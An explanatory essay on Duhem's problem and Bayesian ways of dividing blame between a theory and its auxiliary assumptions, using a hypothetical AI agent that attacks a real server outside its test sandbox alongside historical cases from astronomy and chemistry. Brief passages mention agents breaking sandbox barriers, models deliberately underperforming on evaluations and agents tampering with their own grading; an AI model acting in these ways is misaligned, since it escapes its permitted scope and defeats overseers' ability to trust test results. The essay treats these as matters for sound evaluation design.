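# Bayesian allocation of blame between a safety claim and its auxiliary assumptions after an AI failure

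## What does a failed prediction refute?

When an experiment contradicts a prediction, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false. There are usually several assumptions, and logic alone cannot show which are false. Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. Bayesian philosophers approach it by asking how confident an investigator was in each assumption before the experiment, and how probable the result would be if that assumption were false. AI developers face the same problem. A developer who claims that a system behaves safely is predicting how tests of it will turn out, and when a test goes wrong, the developer can blame either the system or the test.

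### Duhem's problem

In the simplest account of refutation, a hypothesis implies an observation, the observation does not occur, and so the hypothesis is false. Logicians call this modus tollens. Cuonzo (2006), in *A Paradox Concerning Science and Knowledge*, illustrates it with the hypothesis that coffee causes cancer. If it does, a group of coffee drinkers should show more cancer than a group who drink none, and if the rates are the same, the hypothesis seems false. But the prediction also assumes that the two groups have similar health histories and that someone counted the cases correctly, so the failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis and these assumptions are not all true. For example, coffee might cause cancer, but the rates might match because the people who drank none smoked.

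A supporting assumption of this kind is an auxiliary. A single physics experiment may need many of them, as Duhem showed in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a case from optics. Otto Wiener set out to refute F. E. Neumann's proposition that the vibration in a ray of polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. He derived from it a pattern of light and dark bands, produced the conditions under which they should have appeared, and found none. But his derivation also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and it relied on other assumptions about how a photographic plate responds. Henri Poincaré pointed out that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposition by measuring intensity through potential energy instead. The missing bands therefore showed only that Neumann's proposition or at least one of the auxiliaries was wrong.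 Wiener had to trust all the auxiliaries to blame Neumann's proposition, and Duhem remarks that his conclusion was only as justified as that trust.

Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and inspect the wheels one at a time.

Neither always blaming the theory nor always blaming an auxiliary assumption has a good record. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) recounts two episodes from astronomy that looked much the same at the time. Uranus did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and questioned the auxiliary assumption about the number of planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Mercury's orbit was also off, by less than an eightieth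 of a degree per century, an anomaly so small that it would surely have seemed the fault of some auxiliary assumption. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and the discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915.

### The Quine–Duhem thesis

Duhem's logical point is that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. This point is often combined with a much stronger claim, the Quine–Duhem thesis. Gershman (2019), who examines how Bayesian reasoning handles ad hoc auxiliaries, describes the thesis as the view that the problem of assigning credit between central and auxiliary hypotheses is insoluble. If that were right, defenders could protect a theory from disconfirmation for as long as they could think of another auxiliary to give up.

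The other name in the label belongs to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended Duhem's point from physics to the whole of knowledge, logic and mathematics included. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, provided one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere. Gillies thinks that this overreaches. Adams and Le Verrier relied on a long list of assumptions about the solar system, but the list did not include the proposition that bees collect nectar to make honey. (Gillies keeps the name "Duhem–Quine thesis" for a milder combination of the two men's views, one of several uses of the label in circulation.)

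Neither Duhem nor Quine thought that every way of placing the blame was equally reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* stresses that Quine expected people to prefer revisions that disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible, though he considered that preference pragmatic. Duhem appealed to what he called good sense. For example, Newton's particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault found the reverse. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the theory for years by adding corrections to it, then gave it up. He could have kept defending it without violating logic, but Duhem thought that doing so would have gone against good sense.

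Good sense has no rules, however, and Duhem conceded that two camps can quarrel for a long time, each convinced that good sense is on its side. He also warned that vanity makes a physicist too lenient towards his own system. The warning also applies to a developer judging its own product.

Still, the strong thesis is hard to believe in full. Cuonzo tests it on the hypothesis that the earth is a cube. The earth casts a round shadow during an eclipse, but a determined defender could reply that the light on that occasion made cubes cast round shadows. Nobody concludes from this that the shape of the earth is an open question. An account of blame should explain why the reply is bad, and Gillies treats good sense as only the starting point for such an account. Bayesians propose replacing the appeal to good sense with a calculation.

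### A test of an AI agent

Suppose a developer evaluates an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools, on a hacking exercise. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and its instructions permit it to attack any machine it finds there. The safety claim, S, is that the agent attacks only what its instructions permit. The auxiliary assumption, A, is that the sandbox is isolated. S and A together imply that the agent will not attack a real system outside the sandbox. In the failure, E, the agent attacks such a system.

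In this example, "isolated" means that every machine the agent can reach without breaking through a barrier belongs to the exercise. If it meant, more strongly, that no route out of the sandbox could exist, E would refute A by itself and Duhem's problem would not arise. Under the weaker meaning, E could have happened in more than one way. The agent may have broken through a sound barrier, which its instructions did not permit. Or an engineer may have left a connection open, so that the agent came across a company's server among the practice machines and attacked it as part of the exercise. In the second case, S may well be true.

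Such a test assumes more than isolation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 work on AI systems that run experiments, lists the general sources of a failed prediction as the hypothesis, an auxiliary assumption, the way the experiment was carried out, the instrument, the sample, the analysis, and chance, meaning a rare event under a correct model. Most of these have counterparts in evaluations of agents.

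One auxiliary assumption concerns safeguards. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a sandbox inside an outer containment boundary, with monitoring equipment between the two. Evaluators may relax selected safeguards inside the sandbox as long as the outer boundary still prevents harm beyond it. This is sensible engineering, but if S describes the system as customers receive it, with its safeguards on, then a test with some of them off is only indirect evidence about S. Human evaluators also define the agent's permissions in this design, so a further auxiliary is that the instructions were clear. For example, "Attack the target network" is unclear if nobody has listed the network's addresses.

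The outcome may also depend on what the model believed about its situation. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may treat a real server as part of the simulation. Such beliefs can also affect test results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities needed to scheme against its overseers, and warns that even a modestly aware model could deliberately underperform.

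Finally, the logs and the grading have to be right. For AI systems that try to discover scientific laws, *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) separates runs that report a wrong law from runs that crash before giving an answer or give one the grading software cannot read. Only a wrong law counts as evidence about the system's reasoning. An agent may also interfere with its own grading, so the checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) includes running the scoring code outside the agent's environment, keeping reference answers out of its files and verifying the scoring scripts before using them.

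Evidence for one of these auxiliaries does not automatically support the others. Permissions, virtual machines and similar mechanisms can establish that a sandbox is isolated, as *AI Sandboxes* (2026) notes, but other claims about the test need their own evidence. Ignoring the auxiliaries is also risky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence, when the demands of the task may have caused the failure. That paper is about capabilities rather than safety, but the same mistake is possible with a safety claim.

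In the calculations below, isolation is the only auxiliary assumption in doubt. The logs are sound, the instructions are clear, and everyone accepts that E happened.

### Probabilities before and after the failure

Bayesians express confidence as a probability between 0 and 1. The prior of S is the probability the evaluators give it just before they learn E, and the posterior is the probability they give it just afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of E assuming that hypothesis is true.

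Take some invented figures. The evaluators give S a prior of 0.9. They think that E would occur in 2 per cent of tests if S is true and in 14 per cent if S is false. Now imagine 1,000 tests in these proportions. S is true in 900 of them, and E occurs in 18 of the 900. S is false in the other 100, and E occurs in 14. That makes 32 failures, 18 of them by agents that keep to their scope, so the probability of S given E is 18/32, or about 0.56. Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum:

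P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not-S) × P(not-S)]

The rule is a theorem about probabilities held at one time. To cover changes in probability, Bayesians add the principle of conditionalization, which holds that someone who learns only E should adopt their old probability of S given E as their new probability of S. The evaluators should therefore lower their probability of S from 0.9 to 0.56.

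Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds on S, written o(S), are the probability that S is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The odds after E, written o′(S), are

o′(S) = o(S) × P(E given S) / P(E given not-S)

which comes to 9 × 0.02/0.14, or 9 to 7. Odds of 9 to 7 are the same thing as a probability of 9/16, the 0.56 of before.

The figures of 2 and 14 per cent account for the auxiliary A only implicitly. To make it explicit, suppose that the evaluators give A a prior of 0.8 and think that the state of the sandbox is independent of the character of the agent. There are then four combinations of S and A being true or false, and the prior of each is the product of two probabilities. The prior that both are true is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

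| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ~~S true, A true~~ | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S true, A false | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.56 |
| S false, A true | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| S false, A false | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.31 |

E rules out the top row, because S and A together imply that E will not happen. Logic alone rules out nothing else. The top row was by far the most likely combination, and the other three rows have a total prior probability of only 0.28. How the posterior probability is divided among them also depends on the likelihoods. In the table, an agent that keeps to its scope accidentally enters a real system in one leaky sandbox out of ten. An agent that does not keep to its scope attacks a real system half the time when the sandbox is leaky, but gets out of a sound sandbox only one time in twenty, since it has to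 break a barrier. Each row's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products, 0.032.

The posterior of S is the posterior probability of the only surviving row in which S is true. A falls more than S does, from 0.8 to about 0.13. Both can also be false, with probability 0.31 in this example, so the blame need not belong to only one of them.

Judging a single likelihood differently changes the verdict on S, even when the priors and the logical contradiction stay the same. Suppose a safe agent would mistake a real server for a practice machine in only 1 leaky sandbox out of 100, rather than 10. The second row's product shrinks to 0.0018 and the posterior of S falls to 0.11. Suppose instead that the exercise encouraged the mistake so strongly that half of all safe agents would have made it. The posterior of S is then 0.87, barely below its prior.

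The core of the Bayesian reply to the Quine–Duhem thesis is that priors and likelihoods let us calculate how to divide blame between the safety claim and its auxiliary assumptions. The reply is only as strong as the case for the numbers chosen, and a sceptic about principled blame will challenge that case.

### The wording of the safety claim

The second row has a nonzero likelihood only because S, as the developer worded it, is compatible with E when the sandbox leaks. The agent attacked a machine it found in its environment, which its instructions permitted. But "authorised scope" could also mean what the operators intended, and no operator intended an attack on a stranger's server. Suppose the developer had claimed that the agent keeps to this intended scope in any environment. E would contradict that claim whether or not the sandbox was isolated. The likelihood in the second row would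 then be zero, as in the first, and so would the claim's posterior. The developer could still defend the claim by arguing that the log was faulty, if there were reason to doubt that the attack took place.

At the other extreme, the developer might claim only that the agent keeps to its scope whenever the sandbox is isolated. Gillies draws a comparable contrast in physics. Under Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off the ellipse refute the law. Newton's first law is a conditional claim that a body's velocity does not change if no external force acts on it. As Poincaré observed, if a body accelerates for no visible reason, a defender of the law can always suppose an undetected force. A developer with a conditional safety claim can likewise look for an undetected leak in the sandbox. The narrow claim deserves a higher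 prior than the broad one because it asserts less, but it is also less useful to a customer whose network is not isolated.

Some claims specify a rate, for example that the agent leaves its scope in fewer than one run in ten thousand. A single failure does not contradict such a claim even if every auxiliary holds. The top row of the table then has a small likelihood instead of zero, and chance becomes another possible explanation for the failure.

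A developer therefore has to settle the wording of a safety claim before the test. Duhem makes this point about the principle of inertia, the principle that a body left to itself moves in a straight line at constant speed. It has no experimental meaning until someone names a frame of reference, and each frame gives a different law. A physicist whose observations contradict the law stated relative to the earth can restate it relative to the sun, and then relative to the fixed stars. A developer who claimed that an AI system behaves well in any environment, and who after a failure claims this only for isolated sandboxes, has made the same kind of change. The new claim may well be true, but its probability doesn't measure how well the old claim did in the test.

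## How can a theory survive a failed prediction almost unharmed?

In the sandbox example, one failure lowered the probability of the safety claim from 0.9 to 0.56. A theory with the same prior can lose far less. The philosopher Jon Dorling analysed the best-known case, from the history of astronomy, in 1979. On his figures, a failed prediction lowered the probability of Newtonian theory by less than half a percentage point, while the auxiliary assumption behind the prediction lost nearly all its probability.

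### The moon's acceleration

Astronomers had observed that the moon seemed to be speeding up very slowly in its orbit. Laplace calculated the acceleration that Newtonian theory implied, and scientists regarded its agreement with the observations as a triumph for the theory. But Laplace had made a mathematical error. When John Couch Adams corrected it, the agreement disappeared, and scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment.

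Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, calls the episode an almost perfect controlled experiment, because the observations stayed the same and only their relation to the theory changed. Yet scientists gave great weight to the apparent success and almost none to the failure. Dorling argues that Bayes' rule would have led them to the same reactions, so these reactions don't show that they were dogmatic.

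Astronomers timed the moon by the earth's rotation, so if the rotation slowed, each day would last longer, and the moon would travel further in a day and appear to speed up. Friction from the tides can slow the earth. Dorling also mentions permanent winds, the expansion of the crust as mountains form, and changes in the density of the upper atmosphere. The prediction therefore needed an auxiliary assumption, A, that all such influences together were too small to matter. Dorling takes this to mean that they contributed no more than about a tenth of the observed acceleration. After Adams's correction, scientists gave up A and kept Newton's theory.

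### The calculation

Dorling's figures are guesses at how a typical mid-nineteenth-century scientist would have bet before learning of the conflict. T is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used, and E is the observed acceleration. T has a prior of 0.9 and A has a prior of 0.6, and the two are independent.

If A is false, something is disturbing the earth's rotation by an unknown amount. The resulting acceleration would have the right sign and be within 10 per cent of the right size only by luck. Dorling puts the probability of such a match at 0.05, whether T is true or false.

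If T is false and A is true, some rival theory of gravity has to explain the acceleration without help from the tides. Dorling thinks that few could have done so. Most of the serious rivals had equations of motion that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and such equations should not produce a long-term speeding up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but it was hard to keep it from being far too large. Laplace had shown that one attractive class of these theories gave too large an effect unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore supposes that theories that could produce the right kind of effect had only 2 per cent of the probability that a scientist gave to all the rivals, known and unknown. They would also need to get the size right, and he again puts the chance of that at 1 in 20. The likelihood of E is then 0.02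 × 0.05 = 0.001.

If T and A are both true, the likelihood is 0. The calculation runs as follows:

P(E given T true) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02

P(E given T false) = 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0206

P(E) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0206 = 0.02006

P(T given E) = 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.02006 = 0.897

P(E given A true) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

P(A given E) = 0.6 × 0.0001 / 0.02006 = 0.003

The probability of T barely changes because E is nearly as probable if T is true (0.02) as if T is false (0.0206). The probability of A falls sharply because E is 500 times as probable if A is false (0.05) as if A is true (0.0001).

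Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, goes through the same steps and calls this a homework problem because the task is to find numbers that yield a verdict already known from history.

### Why success counted for more than failure

The same figures also cover the period before Adams found the error. If T and A together had implied the observed acceleration, the likelihood given both would be 1 instead of 0. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, reports from Dorling's 1979 paper that, with the other likelihoods unchanged, T then rises from 0.9 to 0.996 and A from 0.6 to 0.964. The success would have multiplied the odds on T by about 30, whereas the failure multiplied them by 100/103.

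Part of the reason is that a precise prediction earns a theory more credit when it succeeds but does no extra damage when it fails in this way. Suppose T and A had implied only the sign and rough size of the acceleration, and the chance of getting these right by luck was 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20. Every nonzero likelihood in the failed case would be ten times as large, the factors of ten would cancel, and T would still end at 0.897. In the successful case, however, T would rise only to 0.972. Dorling noticed the cancellation only after 1979. He had previously thought that the precision of the hard sciences helped to explain why refutations did so little harm.

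Dorling concluded in 1979 that a theory could go through a long series of such refutations, with only an occasional success, and still become more probable on average. His conclusion assumes that a different small group of rivals explains each failure. If the same rivals explained every failure, they would become more probable relative to the theory each time.

Dorling described his paper as an attack on the "cavalier attitude" to refutations that he found in Imre Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and some of Thomas Kuhn's followers. Lakatos had held that scientists may protect the core of a research programme by blaming auxiliary assumptions. Dorling thought this cavalier attitude was justified only under stringent conditions. Among other things, the theory must start with a probability well above one half and have no plausible rival that readily explains the anomaly.

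### A shorter formula

Dorling's 1982 paper reduces the calculation to a formula that shows which quantities matter. The paper starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on T by P(E given T true) / P(E given T false).

E cannot happen if T and A are both true. If T is true, E therefore requires A to be false:

P(E given T true) = P(E given T true, A false) × P(A false)

If T is false, E can happen whether A is true or false:

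P(E given T false) = P(E given T false, A true) × P(A true) + P(E given T false, A false) × P(A false)

Both lines assume that T and A are independent, so that A has the same probability whether T is true or false. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

o′(T) = o(T) / (s + r × o(A))

where

r = P(E given T false, A true) / P(E given T true, A false)

s = P(E given T false, A false) / P(E given T true, A false)

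The ratio r measures how well the rivals predict E when the auxiliary holds, compared with how well the theory predicts E when the auxiliary fails. The ratio s compares the rivals with the theory when the auxiliary fails for both. (In the sandbox example r was 0.5 and s was 5, so the odds on the safety claim became 9/(5 + 0.5 × 4), the same 9 to 7 as before.)

In the lunar case s is 1. Once an unknown influence is disturbing the earth's rotation, the moon's apparent acceleration no longer helps to decide between Newton and his rivals. Dorling thinks that this holds for many experiments in which the auxiliary has failed. With s equal to 1, his formula is

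o′(T) = o(T) / (1 + r × o(A))

and the matching formula for the auxiliary is

o′(A) = r × P(T false) × o(A)

In the moon example, r is 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 and o(A) is 1.5. The odds on T fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.7, and the odds on A fall from 1.5 to 0.003. These odds match the earlier posterior probabilities of 0.897 and 0.003.

The damage to T depends on the product r × o(A). A scientist who trusts A more can blame it less, and so must lower the odds on T further. But if r is small, even great trust in A does limited damage to T. With r at 0.02, the odds on A must reach 50 to 1, a probability of about 0.98, before the failure halves the odds on T.

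### The less probable hypothesis need not lose most

Dorling had believed, roughly, that T survived because it was more probable than A to begin with, and he tested this by changing the priors. The table gives the results for his r of 0.02 and, for comparison, the results if the rivals predicted E well enough to make r equal to 1. In both cases s is 1.

| Priors of T and A | Posteriors of T and A if r = 0.02 | Posteriors of T and A if r = 1 |
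|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.78 and 0.13 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.067 | 0.13 and 0.78 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.75 and 0.165 | 0.08 and 0.91 |

With priors of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the theory loses 4 percentage points and the auxiliary loses 83. Dorling expected this to surprise most philosophers. He also thought it might describe some scientists of the time, who were less sure than most of Newtonian theory and doubted that tidal friction could be large enough. He estimated that scientists' confidence in the auxiliary ranged from a little under a half to about 0.99. The auxiliary takes most of the blame throughout that range.

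The fall from 0.9 to 0.75 in the last row is larger than it looks, because the odds on T have dropped to about a third of their earlier value. Evidence of the same strength would take a theory from 0.5 to 0.25. This is why Dorling prefers to compare changes in odds.

He concludes that, in general, when a conjunction of hypotheses is refuted, the most probable one need not lose the least probability, nor the least probable one the most. How much each loses depends far more on the alternatives to it and on how well they predict the result. In the lunar case, the deciding factor is the low figure for the rivals, 2 per cent.

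The right-hand column shows how far this goes. When r and s are both 1, the formulas become

o′(T) = P(A false) × o(T)

o′(A) = P(T false) × o(A)

The hypothesis with the higher prior now loses less probability, as most people would expect. Dorling associates this pattern with crucial experiments, which scientists design to decide between a theory and its main rival.

One of Dorling's examples is Holt's test of quantum theory, which predicts certain correlations that the competing local hidden-variable theories rule out. Holt did not find them, but an apparatus that was not sensitive enough would have missed them whichever theory was true. Dorling supposes that Holt slightly favoured the hidden-variable theories, giving quantum theory a prior of 0.45, and gave his apparatus a 0.8 probability of being sensitive enough. The result then lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14. It also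 lowers confidence in the apparatus to 0.69, even though Holt had obtained the result he expected. Dorling thinks Holt did not publish because there was still a chance of more than 30 per cent that his apparatus could not have detected the correlations. Clauser then found signs of them with a different apparatus. Even if Holt gave that apparatus only a 0.5 probability of being sensitive enough, and allowed a 1 per cent chance that Clauser's data were a fluke, his probability for quantum theory would recover to 0.89.

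### Theories whose rivals predict the failure

Dorling contrasts Newton's theory with those of Marx and Freud. On his reading, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline over the long run under capitalism, but they rose. A defender could reply that workers gained more power within the system, or that employers were kinder, than Marx had assumed. But Marx needed the opposite assumptions to predict a revolution, so his confidence in them must have been close to 1. Under the rival theories, rising living standards were almost certain. With r at least about 1 and o(A) very large, Marx's theory is in a position like the one at the bottom right of the table, where a prior of 0.9 falls to 0.08.

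In Dorling's telling of the Freud example, Freud inferred from a patient's dream about white wolves that the patient had seen his parents having sex when he was a small child, but the parents denied the details. Freud could answer that they had repressed the memory, which means giving up the auxiliary assumption that their testimony was reliable. But if Freud's theory was false and the parents were reliable, one would expect them to deny it, so the ratio r is high again.

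The assumption of independence is also questionable in this case. Freud's theory makes predictions about when people repress memories, so the probability that the parents' testimony was reliable may depend on whether the theory is true. Dorling proposes describing the circumstances in which repression should occur without relying on the theory, and using that description as the auxiliary. The calculation is still possible without independence, but the formulas are longer.

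Dorling also claims that blaming the auxiliary is reasonable in many cases in the hard sciences and unreasonable in most cases in the social sciences. Two examples are weak support for such a broad claim. The formula has no term for discipline, and a physical theory whose rivals predict the anomaly is as vulnerable to it as Marx's theory.

### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach helped to popularise Dorling's solution (Hartmann 2024), and in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989) they added an example from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the other elements were built from hydrogen, which would make their atomic weights whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's should have been 36, but the measured value was 35.83. Prout and the chemist Thomas Thomson blamed such discrepancies on experimental error.

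Prout's own paper, which *Elements and Atoms* reproduces with notes, contains a correction of this kind. Prout assumed that the published density of muriatic acid gas, a compound of hydrogen and chlorine, was wrong in the same proportion as those of oxygen and nitrogen, since the experimenters had worked in a similar way. He admitted that this was "not rigidly accurate". He calculated from the corrected figure that chlorine is 2.5 times as dense as air, which is 36 times the density he gave for hydrogen. Thomson had found 2.483, which would make chlorine about 35.8 times as dense as hydrogen.

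In Howson and Urbach's analysis, T is Prout's hypothesis and A is the assumption that the measurements were accurate enough to test it. The priors are the same as in the lunar case, 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A. According to *The Duhem Problem*, the measured weight of chlorine lowers the probability of T to 0.878 and that of A to 0.073. If the prior for T is 0.7 instead, the posteriors are 0.65 for T and 0.21 for A.

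Both pairs of results correspond to r = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The value of r is 25 times as large as in the lunar case because a rival could easily allow a fractional weight. If atomic weights need not be whole multiples, an accurate measurement could give 35.83. The value of s is below 1 because a rough measurement is more likely to land close to 36 if the true weight is 36 than if it could be anything. Dorling's shorter formula assumes that s is 1, so it does not apply here and would give 0.84 for T. The longer formula gives odds of 9/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 7.2, or a probability of 0.878.

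With these values, the odds on T fall by a fifth for every chemist who gives A a prior of 0.6, whatever their prior for T. A sceptic who started with T at 0.2 would end at 0.17, and would still give the measurements an even chance of being accurate. After learning the weight of chlorine, chemists would therefore have disagreed about Prout's hypothesis almost as much as before, and would have begun to dispute the measurements as well.

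*The Duhem Problem* objects that 0.9 is too high a prior for chemists in general, because Continental chemists had always doubted Prout's hypothesis and Jean Stas considered it an illusion by the middle of the century. It also objects that the evidence for the hypothesis came from much the same techniques as the measurement of chlorine, so anyone who dismisses the measurement because the techniques were too crude must dismiss that evidence too.

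This second objection means that T and A were not independent. If the two priors stay at 0.9 and 0.6, this has little effect on the result, and T ends at about 0.86 even with the strongest dependence they allow. The objection casts more doubt on the prior of 0.9, since a chemist who doubted the measurements should not have been so confident in a hypothesis based on them.

Prout's hypothesis was false in its original form. Chemists determined the atomic weight of oxygen conclusively in 1895, and *Edward Williams Morley and the Atomic Weight of Oxygen* (2010) describes this as the hypothesis's final refutation. The discovery of isotopes in the early twentieth century then explained why chlorine had never fitted. Chlorine is a mixture of atoms of different weights, and the Linda Hall Library gives its atomic weight as 35.45. The old figure of 35.83 was therefore inaccurate, so T and A were both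 false, a combination with a posterior of only about 0.05 on Howson and Urbach's figures. The case shows that a theory can keep a high probability after a failed prediction and still be wrong, though it does not show that Prout's supporters reasoned badly from what they knew.

### When a refuting result supports the theory

In the cases so far, the failed prediction lowered the theory's probability at least a little, but a failed prediction can also raise it. By the longer formula, the odds on T go up whenever s + r × o(A) is less than 1. This happens if the observed result is very improbable under the rival theories, whether or not the auxiliary holds, but fairly likely if the theory is true and the auxiliary is false.

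One of Dorling's examples is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the theory that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. In his account, the result matched the theory's prediction except that it was off by a factor of 2. The calculation was so simple that a mistake was hard to believe, and physicists could think of no outside influence to explain the difference. They attributed the difference to some unknown cause.

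The auxiliary, A, is that no such cause existed, and Dorling puts the odds on it at 1,000 to 1 or more. Most of the blame can still fall on A, because there was no reason to expect a result anywhere near this one if magnetism had nothing to do with circulating currents. Dorling thinks the probability of the result in that case was considerably less than 1 in 1,000, with or without an unknown cause. He thinks the result was quite likely if the theory was true and an unknown cause was at work.

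Suppose r and s are both 1 in 10,000 and the odds on A are 1,000 to 1. Then s + r × o(A) is about 0.1, and the odds on the theory rise tenfold. If the theory's probability was 0.5, it rises to 0.91, while A's falls from 0.999 to 0.09. Physicists did accept the experiment as support for the theory, and relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor of 2.

The verdict depends heavily on how improbable the result was under the rival theories. If r and s were 1 in 1,000, the odds on the theory would hardly change, but if they were 1 in 100, the odds would fall to a tenth of their earlier value. Anyone who claims that a failed prediction supports a theory therefore needs a good reason to think nothing else would have produced the result.

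Dorling explains why the theory could not have gained probability from every possible result. Anyone who had learned only that the prediction was wrong would have had to lower the probability of the theory. The actual result gave additional information, which favoured the theory. Other wrong results, such as no effect at all, would have counted against it, and exact agreement would have supported it more strongly than the actual result did. Before an experiment, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal the prior, so if some outcomes would raise the probability of the theory, others must lower it.

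Hal Caswell, an evolutionary biologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, applied Dorling's 1979 analysis to results in his field and pointed out to Dorling that such cases occur. Dorling thinks less exotic versions are common. A physicist may derive a prediction through a long and delicate calculation and find that the observed value is close to it but not equal. Even after careful checking, the odds that the calculation contains no mistake may be only about 9 to 1. If the rival theories give no reason to expect a value near the observed one, the physicist can reasonably suspect an undiscovered mistake and become more confident in the theory.

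## Do the details of a failure matter, or only the priors?

The Einstein–de Haas experiment contradicted a prediction but still supported the theory behind it, because physicists learned more from the measured value than that the prediction was wrong. The philosopher Michael Strevens saw a problem here for the Bayesian treatment of blame. A posterior probability reflects all the evidence, including parts unrelated to the refutation, so it does not show how the refutation alone divides the blame. In 2001 he proposed a way to isolate the refutation's effect. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that his method oversimplifies Duhem's problem, and the exchange continued until 2007.

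### Two effects in one posterior

Bayes' rule always gives T some posterior probability after E, provided the priors and likelihoods are well defined. Strevens thought this did not yet solve Duhem's problem. Someone who accepts the Quine–Duhem thesis denies that refuting a conjunction bears on its parts in any principled way. A fall in the probability of T after E does not show that this person is wrong, because something other than the refutation of the conjunction may have caused it.

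A laboratory's letter might report two results: a measurement that T and A together rule out, and an outcome from an unrelated experiment that is 20 times as probable if T is true as if T is false. Suppose that T has a prior of 0.5 and A a prior of 0.8, that the two are independent, and that we learn from the measurement only that they are not both true. The measurement then lowers the probability of T to 0.17, and the second result raises it to 0.8. If E is the whole letter, a reader should end up more confident in T, even though the failed prediction counted against it.

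Strevens calls such additional influences "Newstein effects", after an imaginary case he devised. They are harder to notice when a single measurement both refutes the conjunction and, through its exact value, favours one of the surviving possibilities.

### The partial posterior

Anyone who learns E learns at least that T and A are not both true. Strevens's partial posterior is the probability T would have if that were all they learned. With Q for the partial posterior,

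Q(T) = P(T given that T and A are not both true)

If T is true and the two are not both true, A must be false. So

Q(T) = P(T true, A false) / [1 − P(T true, A true)]

The numerator is P(T) × (1 − P(A given T)), and the probability that both are true is P(A given T) × P(T). Substituting these gives

Q(T) = P(T) × (1 − P(A given T)) / (1 − P(A given T) × P(T))

The formula contains no likelihoods. It uses P(A given T) instead of P(A) because T and A may not be independent.

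The higher a theory's prior, the smaller the share of its probability that the refutation removes. If P(A given T) is 0.6, a prior of 0.9 falls to 0.78, a loss of about an eighth. A prior of 0.5 falls to 0.29, and a prior of 0.1 falls to 0.04, a loss of more than half.

The other property is that greater confidence in the auxiliary shifts blame to the theory. If T has a prior of 0.9 and P(A given T) rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, Q(T) falls from 0.78 to 0.47 and then to 0.08. Exchanging T and A in the formula gives Q(A), so greater confidence in the theory likewise shifts blame to the auxiliary. Strevens points out that this agrees with common sense, since people usually suspect the hypothesis they are less sure of. He thinks the point is worth proving because Quine and others had made philosophers doubt it.

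The first property depends partly on the scale. In odds, the formula becomes

odds on T after the refutation = o(T) × (1 − P(A given T))

The prior of T no longer affects the size of the loss. If P(A given T) is 0.6, the refutation multiplies the odds on any theory by 0.4, however probable the theory was beforehand. A highly probable theory seems to lose little because, as Dorling had warned, a large change in odds looks small near the top of the probability scale.

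### Dorling's cases in two steps

With Dorling's priors for the moon's acceleration, 0.9 for Newtonian theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, the partial posteriors are

Q(T) = 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.54) = 0.783

Q(A) = 0.6 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.54) = 0.130

Dorling's posteriors were 0.897 and 0.003. The two calculations use the same priors and the same rule, so the difference must come from the likelihoods. If T and A are independent, the odds formula above becomes o(T) × P(A false), which is Dorling's formula with r and s both equal to 1. With these values, E is equally probable in each of the three combinations that survive the refutation, so it gives no reason to favor any of them. Strevens and Dorling therefore disagree only about how much evidence E provides beyond the refutation. Gershman cites both as sources of a single Bayesian framework, which is mathematically accurate.

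Any of the earlier calculations can therefore be done in two steps. The first uses only the fact that T and A are not both true, and the second uses the rest of E.

| Case | Priors of T and A | After the refutation alone | After all of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon's acceleration | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.78 and 0.13 | 0.90 and 0.003 |
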